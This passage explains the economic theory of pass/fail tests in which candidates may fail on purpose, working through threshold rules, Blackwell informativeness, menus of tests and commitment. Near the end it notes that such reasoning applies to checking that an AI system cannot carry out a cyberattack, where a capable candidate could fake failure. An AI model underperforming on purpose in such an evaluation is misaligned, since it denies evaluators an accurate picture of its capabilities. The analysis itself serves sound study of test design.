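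A threshold is sometimes still the best rule when effort is a burden to the candidate. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider an employer who wants to motivate a worker of known ability but can't pay more than a fixed maximum. If the employer judges only total output at the end, the best contract pays the maximum above some bar and nothing below it. If the bar is too easy or too hard, effort barely changes the worker's chance of clearing it. Effort makes the most difference when the bar is halfway between the average output with effort and the average output without it.

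If the maximum payment is barely enough to motivate the worker, the employer does better by adding a review partway through. The worst performers at that review lose their jobs without pay, and the very best receive the full payment at once and stop working. The rest continue, and those with better results so far face a lower final bar. As a result, two workers with the same total output can receive different pay, depending on when they produced it.

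## How does the threshold property extend from parts of a test to the whole?

Under a rule with the cutoff property, no candidate gains by failing on purpose. To show that the tester needs no other kind of rule, Deb and Stewart take an arbitrary rule and change it piece by piece into one that has this property, without lowering a good type's chance of passing or raising a bad type's. They keep the last section's assumptions: a single repeated task, free effort and group monotonicity (no bad type is more able than any good one).

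### The test as a tree

A test of three attempts can be drawn as a tree that splits in two at each attempt and ends in eight complete histories, each with a verdict. A *branch* is everything that can follow a given record. For example, the branch after a first success ends in SSS, SSF, SFS and SFF.

A branch has a cutoff k\* if, within it, candidates with more than k\* successes pass and those with fewer fail, where the count includes successes from before the branch began. If a branch has a cutoff, every smaller branch inside it has the same one, because the smaller branch's histories all belong to the larger branch too. Going from smaller branches to larger ones is harder, because two neighbouring branches can each have a cutoff even when no single cutoff works for both.

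A branch can have more than one cutoff. Under the rule "pass if the last two attempts both succeed", only SSS passes after a first success, so 2 and 3 are cutoffs for that branch. After a first failure, only FSS passes, so 1 and 2 are cutoffs. Since 2 is a cutoff for both branches, it is a cutoff for the whole test.

The rule "the first attempt decides" has no such overlap. Everyone passes after a first success, so the cutoff can be 0 or 1, but nobody passes after a first failure, so the cutoff can only be 2 or 3.

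### The exchange step

Deb and Stewart join such branches by moving passing probability from a history with fewer successes to one with more. Under the rule "the first attempt decides", the tester passes SFF, which has one success, and fails FSS, which has two. Their method lowers the probability of passing after SFF from 1 to 0 and raises the probability after FSS in return.

Suppose the good type has ability 0.8 and the bad type 0.5. The good type produces SFF with probability 0.032 and FSS with probability 0.128. Because FSS is four times as likely, raising its verdict from 0 to 0.25 exactly offsets lowering the verdict on SFF from 1 to 0, and the good type still passes 80% of the time. The bad type produces each history with probability 0.125, so it loses 0.125 and regains only a quarter of that. Its pass rate falls from 50% to 40.6%.

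| History | Successes | Verdict if the first attempt decides | Verdict after the exchange | Verdict after evening out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSF | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| SFS | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| FSS | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| SFF | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FSF | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FFS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FFF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the exchange, 2 is a cutoff for both branches and so for the whole test. The verdicts at exactly two successes still depend on their order. The last column replaces these verdicts with their average, (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75, so the verdict now depends only on the number of successes. Three successes always pass, and two pass with probability 0.75. This replacement doesn't change either type's pass rate.

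Longer tests need more exchanges. With five attempts, the rule "the first attempt decides" passes SFFFF and fails FSSSS. FSSSS has three more successes and is 64 times as likely as SFFFF for the good type, so giving up SFFFF raises the verdict at FSSSS by only 1/64. The tester next gives up the four histories with a first success and one other, each of which adds 1/16. Histories with a first success and two others add 1/4 each, and the tester has to give up two of these completely and most of a third one before FSSSS passes for certain.

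After eight exchanges in all, the two branches share a cutoff of 3. The resulting rule passes candidates with four or five successes, and passes those with three with probability 0.306. The good type still passes 80% of the time, but the bad type now passes only 28%. With ten attempts, the matching threshold would pass the bad type less than 13% of the time, because there is more evidence that the original rule ignored.

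### Why the weakest good type sets the rate

If there are several good types, the tester can't leave all of them exactly as they were. Deb and Stewart set the rate of exchange by the *weakest* good type, the one with the lowest ability, g. Suppose the tester lowers the verdict at a history with k successes by Δ and raises the verdict at one with k + r successes by

Δ × [(1 − g)/g]ʳ.

In a test of n attempts, the pass rate of a type with ability p then changes by

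Δ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ʳ × { pʳ[(1 − g)/g]ʳ − (1 − p)ʳ }.

The expression in braces is zero when p = g, positive when p > g and negative when p < g. This is because an extra success is relatively more likely for more able candidates, so they place a higher value on the history with more successes.

The proof requires group monotonicity at this step. Every other good type has ability g or higher, so it gains or is unaffected, while every bad type has ability g or lower and so loses or is unaffected. The table adds a stronger good type and a weaker bad type to the three-attempt example.

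| Type | Ability | Pass rate if the first attempt decides | Pass rate after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong good | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Weak good | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Strong bad | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.406 |
| Weak bad | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.169 |

If the tester based the rate on the strong good type instead, FSS would rise only to 1/9, and the weak good type's pass rate would fall to 78.2%. If the candidate with ability 0.9 were a bad type, the exchange in the table would help that candidate, and the repair would no longer be safe.

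The tester could also set the rate by the strongest bad type instead of the weakest good type, raising FSS to 1. This gives the ordinary "two out of three" rule, under which the strong bad type still passes 50% of the time and the weak good type's pass rate rises to 89.6%. Any verdict at FSS between 0.25 and 1 helps the tester whatever the prior, and group monotonicity guarantees that the lower end of this range is never above the upper end. Deb and Stewart's choice gives the weakest good type none of the benefit. This is enough for the proof, but it may not be the best choice for a particular prior. With one good type (0.8), one bad type (0.5) and even odds, the tester's payoff is 0.197 under their choice and 0.198 under "two out of three".

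For a passive candidate, the exchange is a small-scale version of the Neyman–Pearson argument, since it moves passing probability to a history with a higher likelihood ratio. If the candidate is strategic, the tester must also check that the exchange doesn't make anyone start failing on purpose.

In the first of two cases, the success branch is more lenient because its cutoff is lower than the failure branch's, as when the first attempt decides the verdict. The exchange makes the success branch stricter and the failure branch more lenient, but it stops as soon as their cutoffs are equal. Until then, a success followed by any given results earns at least as good a verdict as a failure followed by the same results, so trying remains optimal.

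If the cutoff is higher after a success, the exchange raises verdicts in the success branch and lowers them in the failure branch. This strengthens the incentive to try, so a candidate that was willing to try before the exchange is still willing afterwards. But in this case, candidates may not have been willing to try before the exchange, and the tester has to fix that first.

### Copying a branch when candidates fail on purpose

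A test can be harder after an early success. For example, a candidate that succeeds on the first of three attempts might have to succeed on both of the others, while one that fails the first needs only one success from the other two.

A candidate of ability p passes with probability p² after a first success and 1 − (1 − p)² after a first failure. The second probability is larger for every ability strictly between 0 and 1, so every type fails the first attempt on purpose. The good type then passes 96% of the time and the bad type 75%.

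Deb and Stewart fix this by copying the verdicts from the failure branch onto the success branch, so SSS takes the verdict of FSS, SSF takes that of FSF, and so on. The tester now ignores the first attempt and passes anyone who succeeds on at least one of the last two.

| History | Original verdict | Verdict after copying | Verdict after evening out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSF | 0 | 1 | 1 |
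| SFS | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FSS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFF | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| FSF | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| FFS | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| FFF | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the failure branch changes no type's chance of passing, because every type was already choosing that branch. Each type now has the same chance of passing in either branch, so full effort on the first attempt is as good as deliberate failure.

Averaging the three verdicts at one success gives a count rule with a cutoff of 1, which always passes two or more successes and passes one success with probability 2/3. The good type still passes with probability 0.896 + (2/3 × 0.096) = 0.96 and the bad type with probability 0.5 + (2/3 × 0.375) = 0.75. So the original rule, which seemed stricter on strong starters, was equivalent to a fairly lenient threshold.

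Copying doesn't always produce a single cutoff immediately. Suppose a two-attempt test fails everyone who succeeds on the first attempt, and passes half of those who fail the first and succeed on the second. Again, everyone fails the first attempt on purpose, and the pass rates are 40% for the good type and 25% for the bad. After copying, SS and FS both have a verdict of 0.5, so no number works as a cutoff for the whole test.

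The tester can fix this with one more exchange, lowering FS to 0 and raising SS to 0.625. The good type still passes 40% of the time, but the bad type's pass rate drops to 15.6%. The exchange helps because it makes use of the first attempt, which the copied rule ignored.

### Why all types make the same choice

Copying the failure branch is safe only if every type wants to fail, because the copy could change the pass rates of any types that prefer to try. Deb and Stewart show that once each branch has a cutoff, all types agree on whether to try.

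Because both branches have cutoffs, every type makes full effort after the first attempt, whichever branch it is in. The candidate can compare the branches by the number of further successes each requires. If the success branch has cutoff a and the failure branch has cutoff b, the candidate passes for certain with more than a − 1 further successes in the success branch and with more than b in the failure branch.

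If a − 1 is less than b, the success branch is at least as lenient for every possible run of later results, so every type is willing to try. If a − 1 is greater than b, the failure branch is at least as lenient for every run, so every type is willing to fail on purpose.

If a − 1 equals b, the two branches can give different verdicts only when the candidate has exactly b further successes. For a candidate of ability p with m attempts left, every such run has the same probability, pᵇ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵇ. The candidate therefore adds up the verdicts for these runs in each branch and chooses the branch with the higher total. The totals don't depend on p, so candidates of every ability rank the branches the same way.

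For example, suppose that in a three-attempt test, a candidate who succeeds on both of the last two attempts always passes, and one who fails both never does. A candidate who succeeds on exactly one of them passes with probability 1 after SSF, 0.4 after SFS, and 0.9 after FSF or FFS. These probabilities sum to 1.4 when the first attempt is a success and 1.8 when it is a failure, so both types prefer to fail the first attempt. The good type passes 92.8% of the time if it fails the first attempt and 86.4% if it succeeds. For the bad type, the figures are 70% and 60%.

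Good and bad types can disagree about whether to try on an attempt if a branch of the test has no cutoff. Suppose that in a two-attempt test, a candidate that succeeds on the first attempt has a 60% chance of passing whatever happens next, while one that fails it passes only by succeeding on the second. The good type fails the first attempt on purpose, because its 80% chance of succeeding on the second is better than 60%. The bad type has only a 50% chance on the second attempt, so it tries on the first. It succeeds there half the time and passes the test 55% of the time overall.

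The tester learns something here, because only a bad type ever succeeds on the first attempt. But the bad type tries only because the lottery raises its chance of passing, so getting this information means passing more bad candidates.

The proof starts with the success branch, where an exchange lowers the verdict at SF from 0.6 to 0 and raises the verdict at SS from 0.6 to 0.75. After a first success, the good type still passes 60% of the time, but the bad type now passes only 37.5% of the time. Both types now prefer to fail the first attempt, so the tester can replace the success branch with a copy of the failure branch. Overall, the good type still passes 80% of the time, and the bad type's pass rate falls from 55% to 50%.

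### From the last attempt back to the first

The tester can apply these repairs to any rule. A single complete history is the smallest branch, and its own count is always a cutoff for it. The tester starts with pairs of histories that differ only in the last result and joins each pair into a branch with one cutoff. If a success on the last attempt earns a worse verdict than a failure, the tester first raises the verdict for success to match, which is the simplest case of copying. The tester then joins these branches in pairs at the previous attempt and continues back to the start, copying where candidates would fail on purpose and exchanging where the cutoffs don't match.

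By Deb and Stewart's Observation 1, a repair that is good for the tester within a branch is never bad for the tester at the start of the test, even though candidates may change their earlier effort to reach or avoid that branch. If the repair raises a type's chance of passing within the branch, the type can keep its old plan for the rest of the test and do at least as well as before. If the repair lowers that chance, the type may avoid the branch, but it could have done so under the old rule too, so it can't end up better off.

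Deb and Stewart organise the same steps as an induction on test length. They assume that any test with one attempt fewer can be repaired so that everyone tries, without hurting good types or helping bad ones. They apply this to the branches after the first attempt, then use exchanges to give each branch a cutoff. All types then agree about the first attempt, and if they want to fail it, copying removes their reason to do so.

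At this point, every type is willing to try throughout the test, so the tester's payoff can't be higher than under the best rule for passive candidates. Lemma 2 requires only this bound. If the branches after the first attempt still have different cutoffs, a final round of exchanges combines them into one. The tester therefore loses nothing, in the strong sense, by using only rules with the cutoff property, even when candidates are strategic.

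### Evening out the verdicts at the cutoff

Under the cutoff property, the verdict can still depend on the order of results when there are exactly k\* successes, so a tester who wants a threshold verdict has to replace all the verdicts at k\* with a single probability.

Averaging the verdicts over histories with equal counts doesn't change the pass rate of a candidate that always tries, because those histories are equally likely. The rule has the cutoff property both before and after the averaging, so full effort is optimal in both cases.

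Averaging verdicts before the rule has the cutoff property can change how candidates behave. Suppose the tester averages the original verdicts, without copying first, in the test that was harder after an early success. The tester would then always pass candidates with three successes, pass those with two with probability 1/3 and those with one with probability 2/3, and never pass those with none. A candidate with one success and one attempt left would fail on purpose, since a second success would halve its chance of passing. The good type would pass 79% of the time, down from 96%, and the bad type 58%, down from 75%. Copying before averaging leaves both pass rates unchanged.

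### Where the proof uses identical tasks

The exchange rate, the agreement between types and the averaging all require that, for each type, histories with the same count are equally likely. This condition fails if the tasks differ, even under group monotonicity.

Deb and Stewart's example has three different tasks in a fixed order. Everyone can succeed on the first task. One good type always succeeds on the second task and succeeds on the third half the time. The other good type succeeds on the second task half the time and always succeeds on the third. The bad type succeeds half the time on each of the last two tasks.

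Deb and Stewart's rule earns 0.70 here. So does a slightly simpler rule, which counts only the second task if the candidate succeeds on the first, and only the third if it fails. The candidate can then use the first attempt to choose which task it will be judged on. The two good types make opposite choices and both pass for certain, while the bad type passes half the time whichever it chooses.

The cutoff is 2 after a success and 1 after a failure, so both branches require one further success. The verdicts at exactly one further success also add up to the same total in each branch. If the tasks were identical, every type would be indifferent between the branches, and the tester would learn nothing from the first attempt. Here, one good type can use only the success on the second task and the other only the success on the third, so they prefer different branches. Replacing either branch with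 a copy of the other would reduce one good type's pass rate from 100% to 50%.

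## Can the tester do better by choosing tasks as results come in?

In computerised exams and job interviews, each question often depends on earlier answers. Deb and Stewart developed their theory for *adaptive* tests like these, in which the tester announces in advance which task will follow which results, as well as the verdicts. They found that if one task is more informative than all the others and group monotonicity holds, the tester should set that task every time and use a threshold. If no task is the most informative, the best test may depend on the order of results and may lead good candidates to fail tasks on purpose.

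### When one task is more informative than another

In an example from an earlier section, good candidates succeed on 90% of attempts at either of two tasks, while bad candidates succeed on 30% of attempts at task A and 80% at task B. A tester who sets only A can imitate B by adding noise, recording a success with probability 11/12 after a real success and 3/4 after a failure. The tester then records a success for good candidates 90% of the time and for bad ones 80% of the time, as on B.

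Adding noise in this way is called *garbling*. One task is *more Blackwell informative* than another if garbling its results can reproduce the other's results for every type. If a type succeeds with probability p on the first task and p′ on the second, there must be two probabilities α_S and α_F, the same for all types, such that

p′ = α_S p + α_F (1 − p).

David Blackwell showed in 1953 that a decision-maker is never worse off with the more informative of two experiments, whatever the decision. The result also holds for sequences of experiments, so if candidates always try and one task is more informative than all the others, the tester can set it every time and lose nothing. If the tester sets A twice and requires two successes, 81% of good candidates and 9% of bad ones pass. The gap is 0.72, compared with at most 0.60 for one attempt at each task. Because both attempts are at the same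 task, the number of successes is again a sufficient statistic.

Deb and Stewart use a weaker definition, because their tester only needs to know whether a candidate is good or bad. For any belief about the candidate's type, garbling has to reproduce only the average success rate of the good types and that of the bad types, and the two probabilities may change with the belief. Their Lemma 1 shows that, under group monotonicity, this is equivalent to two conditions on every pair of a good type and a bad type. If their success rates are g and b on one task and g′ and b′ on another, the first task is more informative when

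g/b ≥ g′/b′ and (1 − b)/(1 − g) ≥ (1 − b′)/(1 − g′).

A success must be stronger evidence for the good type, and a failure stronger evidence for the bad type. The first condition ensures that α_F ≥ 0, and the second ensures that α_S ≤ 1. Group monotonicity ensures the other two bounds, α_F ≤ 1 and α_S ≥ 0.

The weaker definition depends on which types count as good. In one of Deb and Stewart's examples, three types succeed on one task 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, and on another 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the first two types are good, the first task is more informative. If only the first type is good, the first task is no longer more informative, because the first type is twice as likely as the middle type to succeed on the second task, but only 1.125 times as likely on the first. Neither task is more Blackwell informative than the other, since Blackwell's definition ignores which types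 are good.

### Setting the best task every time

Deb and Stewart's main result, Theorem 2, extends Blackwell's conclusion to strategic candidates. If one task is more informative than every other and group monotonicity holds, any test that is best against candidates who always try is also best against strategic ones. The tester can set the most informative task every time and use a threshold verdict, and no type gains by failing on purpose.

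Blackwell's garbling argument doesn't prove this, because replacing task B with task A and garbling the result can hurt a good type. Suppose a test begins with B, and a good type fails it on purpose because the rest of the test is easier after a failure. If the tester sets A instead and garbles the result, a good type who fails A on purpose gets the harder continuation three times out of four.

Garbling can also change which types want to try. If α_F were larger than α_S, a failure would be more likely than a success to lead to the continuation that used to follow success. A candidate who was willing to try on the old task might then fail the new one on purpose. Group monotonicity rules this out for tasks ranked by Blackwell's definition. But under the weaker definition, the right garbling can depend on the tester's beliefs, which depend on how candidates behaved earlier in the test.

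Deb and Stewart instead replace tasks one at a time, starting from the last attempt. If a success on that attempt earns no better verdict than a failure, the tester uses the failure verdict for both results, as in the last section, and can then set any task. Otherwise everyone tries, and the tester sets the most informative task and adjusts the verdicts so that no good type is worse off.

Suppose the last task originally decided the verdict, and the tester replaces it with the most informative task. If the original task was harder for good types, the tester passes only some of the candidates who succeed on the new one, each with probability 2/3 in the invented example below. If the original task was easier for good types, the tester passes everyone who succeeds and gives those who fail some chance of passing, which is 1/2 in the example.

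| Type | Success rate, most informative task | Pass rate, hard task | Pass rate after replacing it | Pass rate, easy task | Pass rate after replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong good | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weak good | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The tester sets the adjustment by looking only at the good types. The two conditions in Lemma 1 then guarantee that the adjustment can't help a bad type.

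The proof next moves back one attempt. Every later attempt now uses the same task, so the tester can use the repairs from the last section to give each branch a cutoff, and all types then agree on whether to try. If they want to fail, the tester copies the failure branch onto the success branch. The result of the current task then doesn't matter, so the tester can replace it with the most informative task. If they are willing to try, the tester replaces the task as before, but mixes the verdicts of two whole branches. Once the proof has worked back to the first attempt, every attempt uses the same task, and Lemma 2 shows that a threshold is best.

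### When there are only two types

Deb and Stewart show in Theorem 4 that if there is one good type and one bad type, and group monotonicity holds, any test that is best against candidates who always try is also best against strategic ones. Both types are willing to try throughout such a test. This holds even if no task is the most informative.

If the good type prefers to fail a task, the tester can copy the failure branch onto the success branch. The good type then passes the test as often as before, and the bad type passes no more often than before. If only the bad type prefers to fail, the tester can copy the success branch onto the failure branch instead.

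This leaves the case where both types strictly prefer to fail. Suppose moving from the success branch to the failure branch would raise the good type's chance of passing by x and the bad type's by y. After a success, the tester's best choice is the success branch, so the odds on the good type are at most y/x. After a failure, the best choice is the failure branch, so the odds are at least y/x. But a success raises the odds and a failure lowers them, so this case can't occur in the best test.

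The order of results can still matter. Suppose the good type succeeds on a hard task 50% of the time and the bad type 5%, while on an easy task the good type succeeds 99% of the time and the bad type 60%. A success on the hard task is strong evidence for the good type, and a failure on the easy task is strong evidence for the bad type, so neither task is more informative than the other. If the two types are equally likely and there are two attempts, the best test starts with the hard task. The tester then sets the easy task after a success or the hard task again after a failure, and passes anyone who succeeds on the second attempt.

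FS therefore passes and SF fails, although both contain one success. The good type passes 74.5% of the time and the bad type 7.75%, which gives a payoff of 0.334. The best threshold on a single repeated task requires at least one success in two attempts at the hard task and gives a payoff of 0.326.

### When the tester wants some candidates to fail

With three types of candidate, the tester can gain by making some candidates fail on purpose. In Deb and Stewart's example, the tester has three attempts and two tasks, and group monotonicity holds.

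| Type | Prior probability | Success rate, easy task | Success rate, hard task | Pass rate, two of three on the hard task | Pass rate, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong good | 6% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weak good | 44% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.4 |

The easy task separates the strong good type from the bad one, but the tester needs the hard task to tell the weak good type from the bad one. Since the strong good type is rare, the best test against candidates who always try uses the hard task three times and requires two successes. Its payoff is 0.074.

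The adaptive test begins with the easy task. After a success, the tester sets the easy task twice more and passes only candidates who succeed both times. After a failure, the tester sets the hard task twice and passes only candidates who fail it the first time and succeed the second.

The strong good type always tries, which guarantees that it passes. The other two types would have only a 25% chance of passing after an early success, so they fail the first two attempts on purpose, and their result then depends on one hard task. The strong good type's higher pass rate adds 0.030 to the payoff and the bad type's higher pass rate subtracts 0.024, so the payoff rises by 0.006 to 0.080. If every type tried throughout, the adaptive test's payoff would be only 0.0475.

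This rule doesn't even have the cutoff property, because some candidates pass with one success while everyone with two fails. It is also an example of the *ratchet effect*, where good performance leads to a tougher standard later.

Even a test designed for candidates who always try can give a good type a reason to fail. Deb and Stewart's next example also has three attempts, with these types:

| Type | Prior probability | Success rate, easy task | Success rate, hard task |
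|---|---|---|---|
| Strong good | 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weak good | 10% | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Bad | 40% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The best test against candidates who always try starts with the easy task. A candidate who succeeds gets the easy task again. The third task is easy if they succeed a second time and hard if they fail, and they must succeed on it to pass. A candidate who fails the first task gets two hard tasks and must succeed on at least one. The weak good type passes with probability 0.16 after succeeding on the first task and 0.2775 after failing it, so it fails on purpose. This strategic behavior raises the tester's payoff to 0.5198, from 0.5175 when everyone tries.

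Deb and Stewart claim that the tester can lower the bad type's pass rate further by failing candidates with the history SFS. Their own success rates don't support this. Under the original test, the bad type passes with probability 0.0190 after an early success and 0.0199 after an early failure, so it already prefers to fail the first attempt. Failing SFS lowers only the first of these probabilities, so the bad type's pass rate stays at 0.0199. The example still shows that trying isn't always optimal.

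Deliberate failure can also hurt the tester. In another example, the test would again be best if everyone tried, but a bad type passes the test 84% of the time if it fails the first task and 72% if it succeeds.

### Less informative tasks and random draws

If candidates always try, the tester can discard any task that is less informative than another available task. But such a task can be useful when candidates are strategic. Deb and Stewart show this with a two-attempt test and two tasks, neither more informative than the other.

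| Type | Prior probability | Success rate, easy task | Success rate, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong good | 2% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weak good | 40% | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Bad | 58% | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Without random draws, the tester does best by setting the easy task and then the hard one, and passing only candidates who succeed at both. The payoff is 0.0285. The best test of any kind also starts with the easy task. If the candidate succeeds, the tester sets the easy task again and passes a candidate who succeeds a second time with probability 0.7. If the candidate fails, the tester sets the hard task and passes the candidate if it succeeds. The weak good type now fails the first task on purpose, the strong good type tries, and the bad type has a 21% chance of passing whether it tries the first task or fails it on purpose. The payoff rises to 0.0305.

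Only the strong good type benefits from succeeding on the first task, so the tester would like to make that task easier, even though this makes it less informative. In the extreme case, anyone who tries succeeds. The first result then gives information about ability only through the candidate's choice of whether to try, yet the payoff rises slightly, to 0.0308.

The tester may also gain by choosing the next task at random. Suppose there is a third task on which the three types succeed 50%, 16% and 12% of the time. After a first success, the tester can set either this task or the easy one, with equal probability, and pass anyone who succeeds. Among those with a first success, the weak good type and the bad type then pass exactly as often as under the 0.7 rule, while the strong good type's chance of passing rises from 63% to 70%.

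### When different tasks are available at different times

Theorem 2 also requires the same tasks to be available throughout the test. The last section's example with three tasks in a fixed order shows why. Everyone can do the first task, and each of the two good types is certain to pass a different one of the two later tasks. Each good type has a prior probability of 40%.

If everyone tries, the best verdict is to pass anyone who succeeds on at least one of the last two tasks. Both good types always pass. The bad type has a 50% chance on each task and so passes 75% of the time, which makes the payoff 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Deb and Stewart's alternative is to pass only SSF and FFS. Each good type uses its first result to select the later task it is sure to pass, and deliberately fails the other. The bad type's pass rate falls to 50%, so the payoff rises to 0.70. The tester has only one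 task available at each attempt and so always uses the most informative one, but the best test still relies on deliberate failure.

Suppose the tester could instead begin with a very hard task, on which the three types succeed with small probabilities 3ε, 2ε and ε. This task is more informative than one that everybody can do, but almost nobody could use it to select the later task, so the tester should prefer the uninformative one. Deb and Stewart state that setting the most informative task at every attempt remains best if that task is also the easiest for every good type.

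### Offering a menu of tests

In these examples, the first attempt lets candidates choose how the tester will judge them. The tester could offer this choice openly, through a *menu* of tests from which each candidate picks one.

Deb and Stewart return to the types with prior probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, but allow only two attempts. The best single test without random draws starts with the easy task, repeats it after a success and switches to the hard task after a failure. It passes candidates who succeed on the second attempt, which gives the tester a payoff of 0.508. The tester can raise this to 0.520 by letting candidates choose between solving two out of two easy tasks and solving at least one out of two hard tasks. The strong good type chooses the easy tasks and always passes. The other two types choose the hard tasks, and their pass rates are 27.75% and 1.99%. They had the same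 pass rates in the earlier three-attempt test, but there they deliberately failed the first attempt to reach the hard tasks, which is unnecessary when the tester offers the choice openly.

The tester never needs a menu with more tests than there are good types (Deb and Stewart, Theorem 6). Removing every test that no good type chooses leaves the good types' choices unchanged and gives bad types fewer options. If there is only one good type, a single test is therefore enough.

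Theorem 5 states that choosing from a menu of tasks does not help the tester if there is a most informative task. The theorem also requires group monotonicity because its proof relies on Theorem 2, but the printed statement omits this condition.

The printed proof has another gap. It first replaces every test on the menu with one that uses only the most informative task, without hurting good types or helping bad ones. It then claims that replacing any of these tests with the best full-effort test helps the good types that chose that test and hurts the bad types that did. But suppose the best full-effort test is "two out of three" and the menu includes "three out of three". With abilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the replacement helps both types, raising the good type's pass rate from 51.2% to 89.6% and the bad type's from 6.4% to 35.2%.

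The theorem still holds, but the last step of the proof changes. By the argument of the last section, the tester can turn each of these single-task tests into a threshold verdict without hurting any good type or helping any bad one. All threshold verdicts on the same number of attempts at one task are ordered by leniency, because a lower threshold, or a higher chance of passing exactly at the threshold, never gives any history a worse verdict. Every type can therefore choose the most lenient test, so the menu is equivalent to that one test. By Theorem 2, the menu can't beat the best full-effort test.

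This argument assumes that candidates care only about passing. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies menus whose options combine a threshold with a reward and a cost. A lenient threshold can then come with a lower reward or a higher cost, so candidates with different private beliefs may choose different thresholds.

### When the tester can't commit

As noted earlier, a threshold on a single repeated task works even if the tester chooses the verdict at the end. If there is a most informative task and group monotonicity holds, the tester doesn't have to commit to the choice of tasks either. On the last attempt, a success makes the tester more confident that the candidate is good, so every candidate tries and the tester sets the most informative task. Since the last task will be the same whatever happens earlier, no candidate gains by failing the attempt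 before it on purpose. The same reasoning applies to each earlier attempt, back to the first.

Tests that rely on deliberate failure may require the tester to commit to the rule in advance. Deb and Stewart return to their first three-type example, but let the strong good type fail the easy task once in a thousand attempts. The best test is unchanged, and the other two types still fail the first two attempts on purpose. A candidate who succeeds on the first attempt and fails the second must therefore be the strong good type, which failed by chance. The rule requires the tester to fail this candidate, but by then the tester would rather pass it.

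If the other types expected leniency, they would try on the first attempt. If everyone who succeeded on it went on to pass, the weak good type would pass 75% of the time and the bad type 70%. The payoff would fall from about 0.08 to 0.04, well below the 0.074 from "two out of three".

The tester needs to commit to verdicts because candidates' effort is hidden. *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* (Hancart, 2022) studies a tester who offers a menu of tests but can't commit to verdicts, with candidates who can't influence their results. In that setting, the best menu gives the tester the same payoff as it would with full commitment. As in Theorem 6, the menu needs no more tests than there are types the tester wants to accept.

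Hancart also found that a less informative test can belong on the menu. Suppose a university wants to admit two types of student, one that always gets a high grade on a test and one that does so half the time. It wants to reject a third type, which gets a high grade two-thirds of the time. For some priors, the university does better by letting students skip the test and admitting two-thirds of those who do. The second type's admission rate then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the other two rates stay the same. If the university can't commit to this policy in advance, it works only if some students of the third type also skip the test, since otherwise the university would admit everyone who skipped it.

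## What if ability counts against the candidate, or good candidates are worse at some tasks?

Deb and Stewart's case for thresholds depends on group monotonicity, the condition that no bad type is more able than a good one at any task. The condition fails when good candidates are specialists who do worse than bad ones at some tasks. It also fails when ability disqualifies a candidate, for instance when a tester wants to confirm that an AI system can't carry out a cyberattack.

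### Good candidates who are specialists

Deb and Stewart's Example 2 has one attempt, two tasks (here called X and Y) and two good types with different strengths.

| Type | Prior probability | Success rate, task X | Success rate, task Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at X | 30% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Good at Y | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Bad | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Task X is more informative than task Y, because the tester can reproduce Y's results from X's by recording a success with probability 0.1 after a real success and 0.6 after a failure. But good candidates as a group succeed on X slightly less often than bad ones (38% against 40%). If everyone tried, the best rule would therefore be to set X and pass those who fail it, for a payoff of 0.01.

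If the tester passed those who fail X, strategic candidates would all fail it on purpose, so everyone would pass and the payoff would be zero. If the tester instead passed those who succeed on X, everyone would try, but the payoff would be −0.01. The tester does better with Y, where good candidates succeed 41% of the time and bad ones 40%. Passing those who succeed on Y earns 0.005.

These payoffs are tiny, but the tester can earn 0.05, ten times as much, by letting candidates choose their task. Each good type picks the task it is better at and passes 50% of the time, while the bad type passes 40% of the time whichever task it picks. Without group monotonicity, a menu can therefore help even when one task is the most informative.

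A threshold can also be a poor choice on a single repeated task. With two attempts at X, the best threshold requires two successes and gives the tester a payoff of 0.003. Suppose the tester instead gives anyone who fails the first attempt a 40% chance of passing the test, and requires those who succeed on it to succeed again. The type that is good at X tries and passes 45% of the time. The type that is good at Y prefers the 40% chance, so it fails on purpose and passes 40% of the time, as does the bad type. The tester's payoff is 0.015, five times the threshold's, even though a candidate who succeeds and then fails does worse than one who fails twice.

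### Copying a weaker candidate

In Theorem 3, Deb and Stewart generalise the example to give a partial converse to their main result. Suppose some bad type is more able than some good type at a task. Then there is a second task, no more informative than the first, and a prior for which no best test of any length uses only the first task.

In the proof, the two types have equal prior probability and the bad type can copy the good one. For example, if the bad type's ability is 0.8 and the good type's is 0.4, the bad type can use half the effort the good type would use at each point. It then has the same chance of success after every history, so it produces each complete record as often as the good type does. Copying may not be the bad type's best plan, but it guarantees that the bad type can pass at least as often as the good type. This holds for every verdict, including those that use the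 order of results or a random draw, so the tester can't earn more than zero.

For the second task, Deb and Stewart swap success and failure, so the good type succeeds with probability 0.6 and the bad type with probability 0.2. If everyone tries, each result is as informative as before, but "two out of three" now yields 0.272. Only the incentives have changed, because candidates can fake a failure but not a success.

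Theorem 3 shows that such a task can be described, but not that a tester can find one. Deb and Stewart suggest that managers should worry more about strategic behaviour in organisations where workers specialise than in those where good workers do better at everything.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

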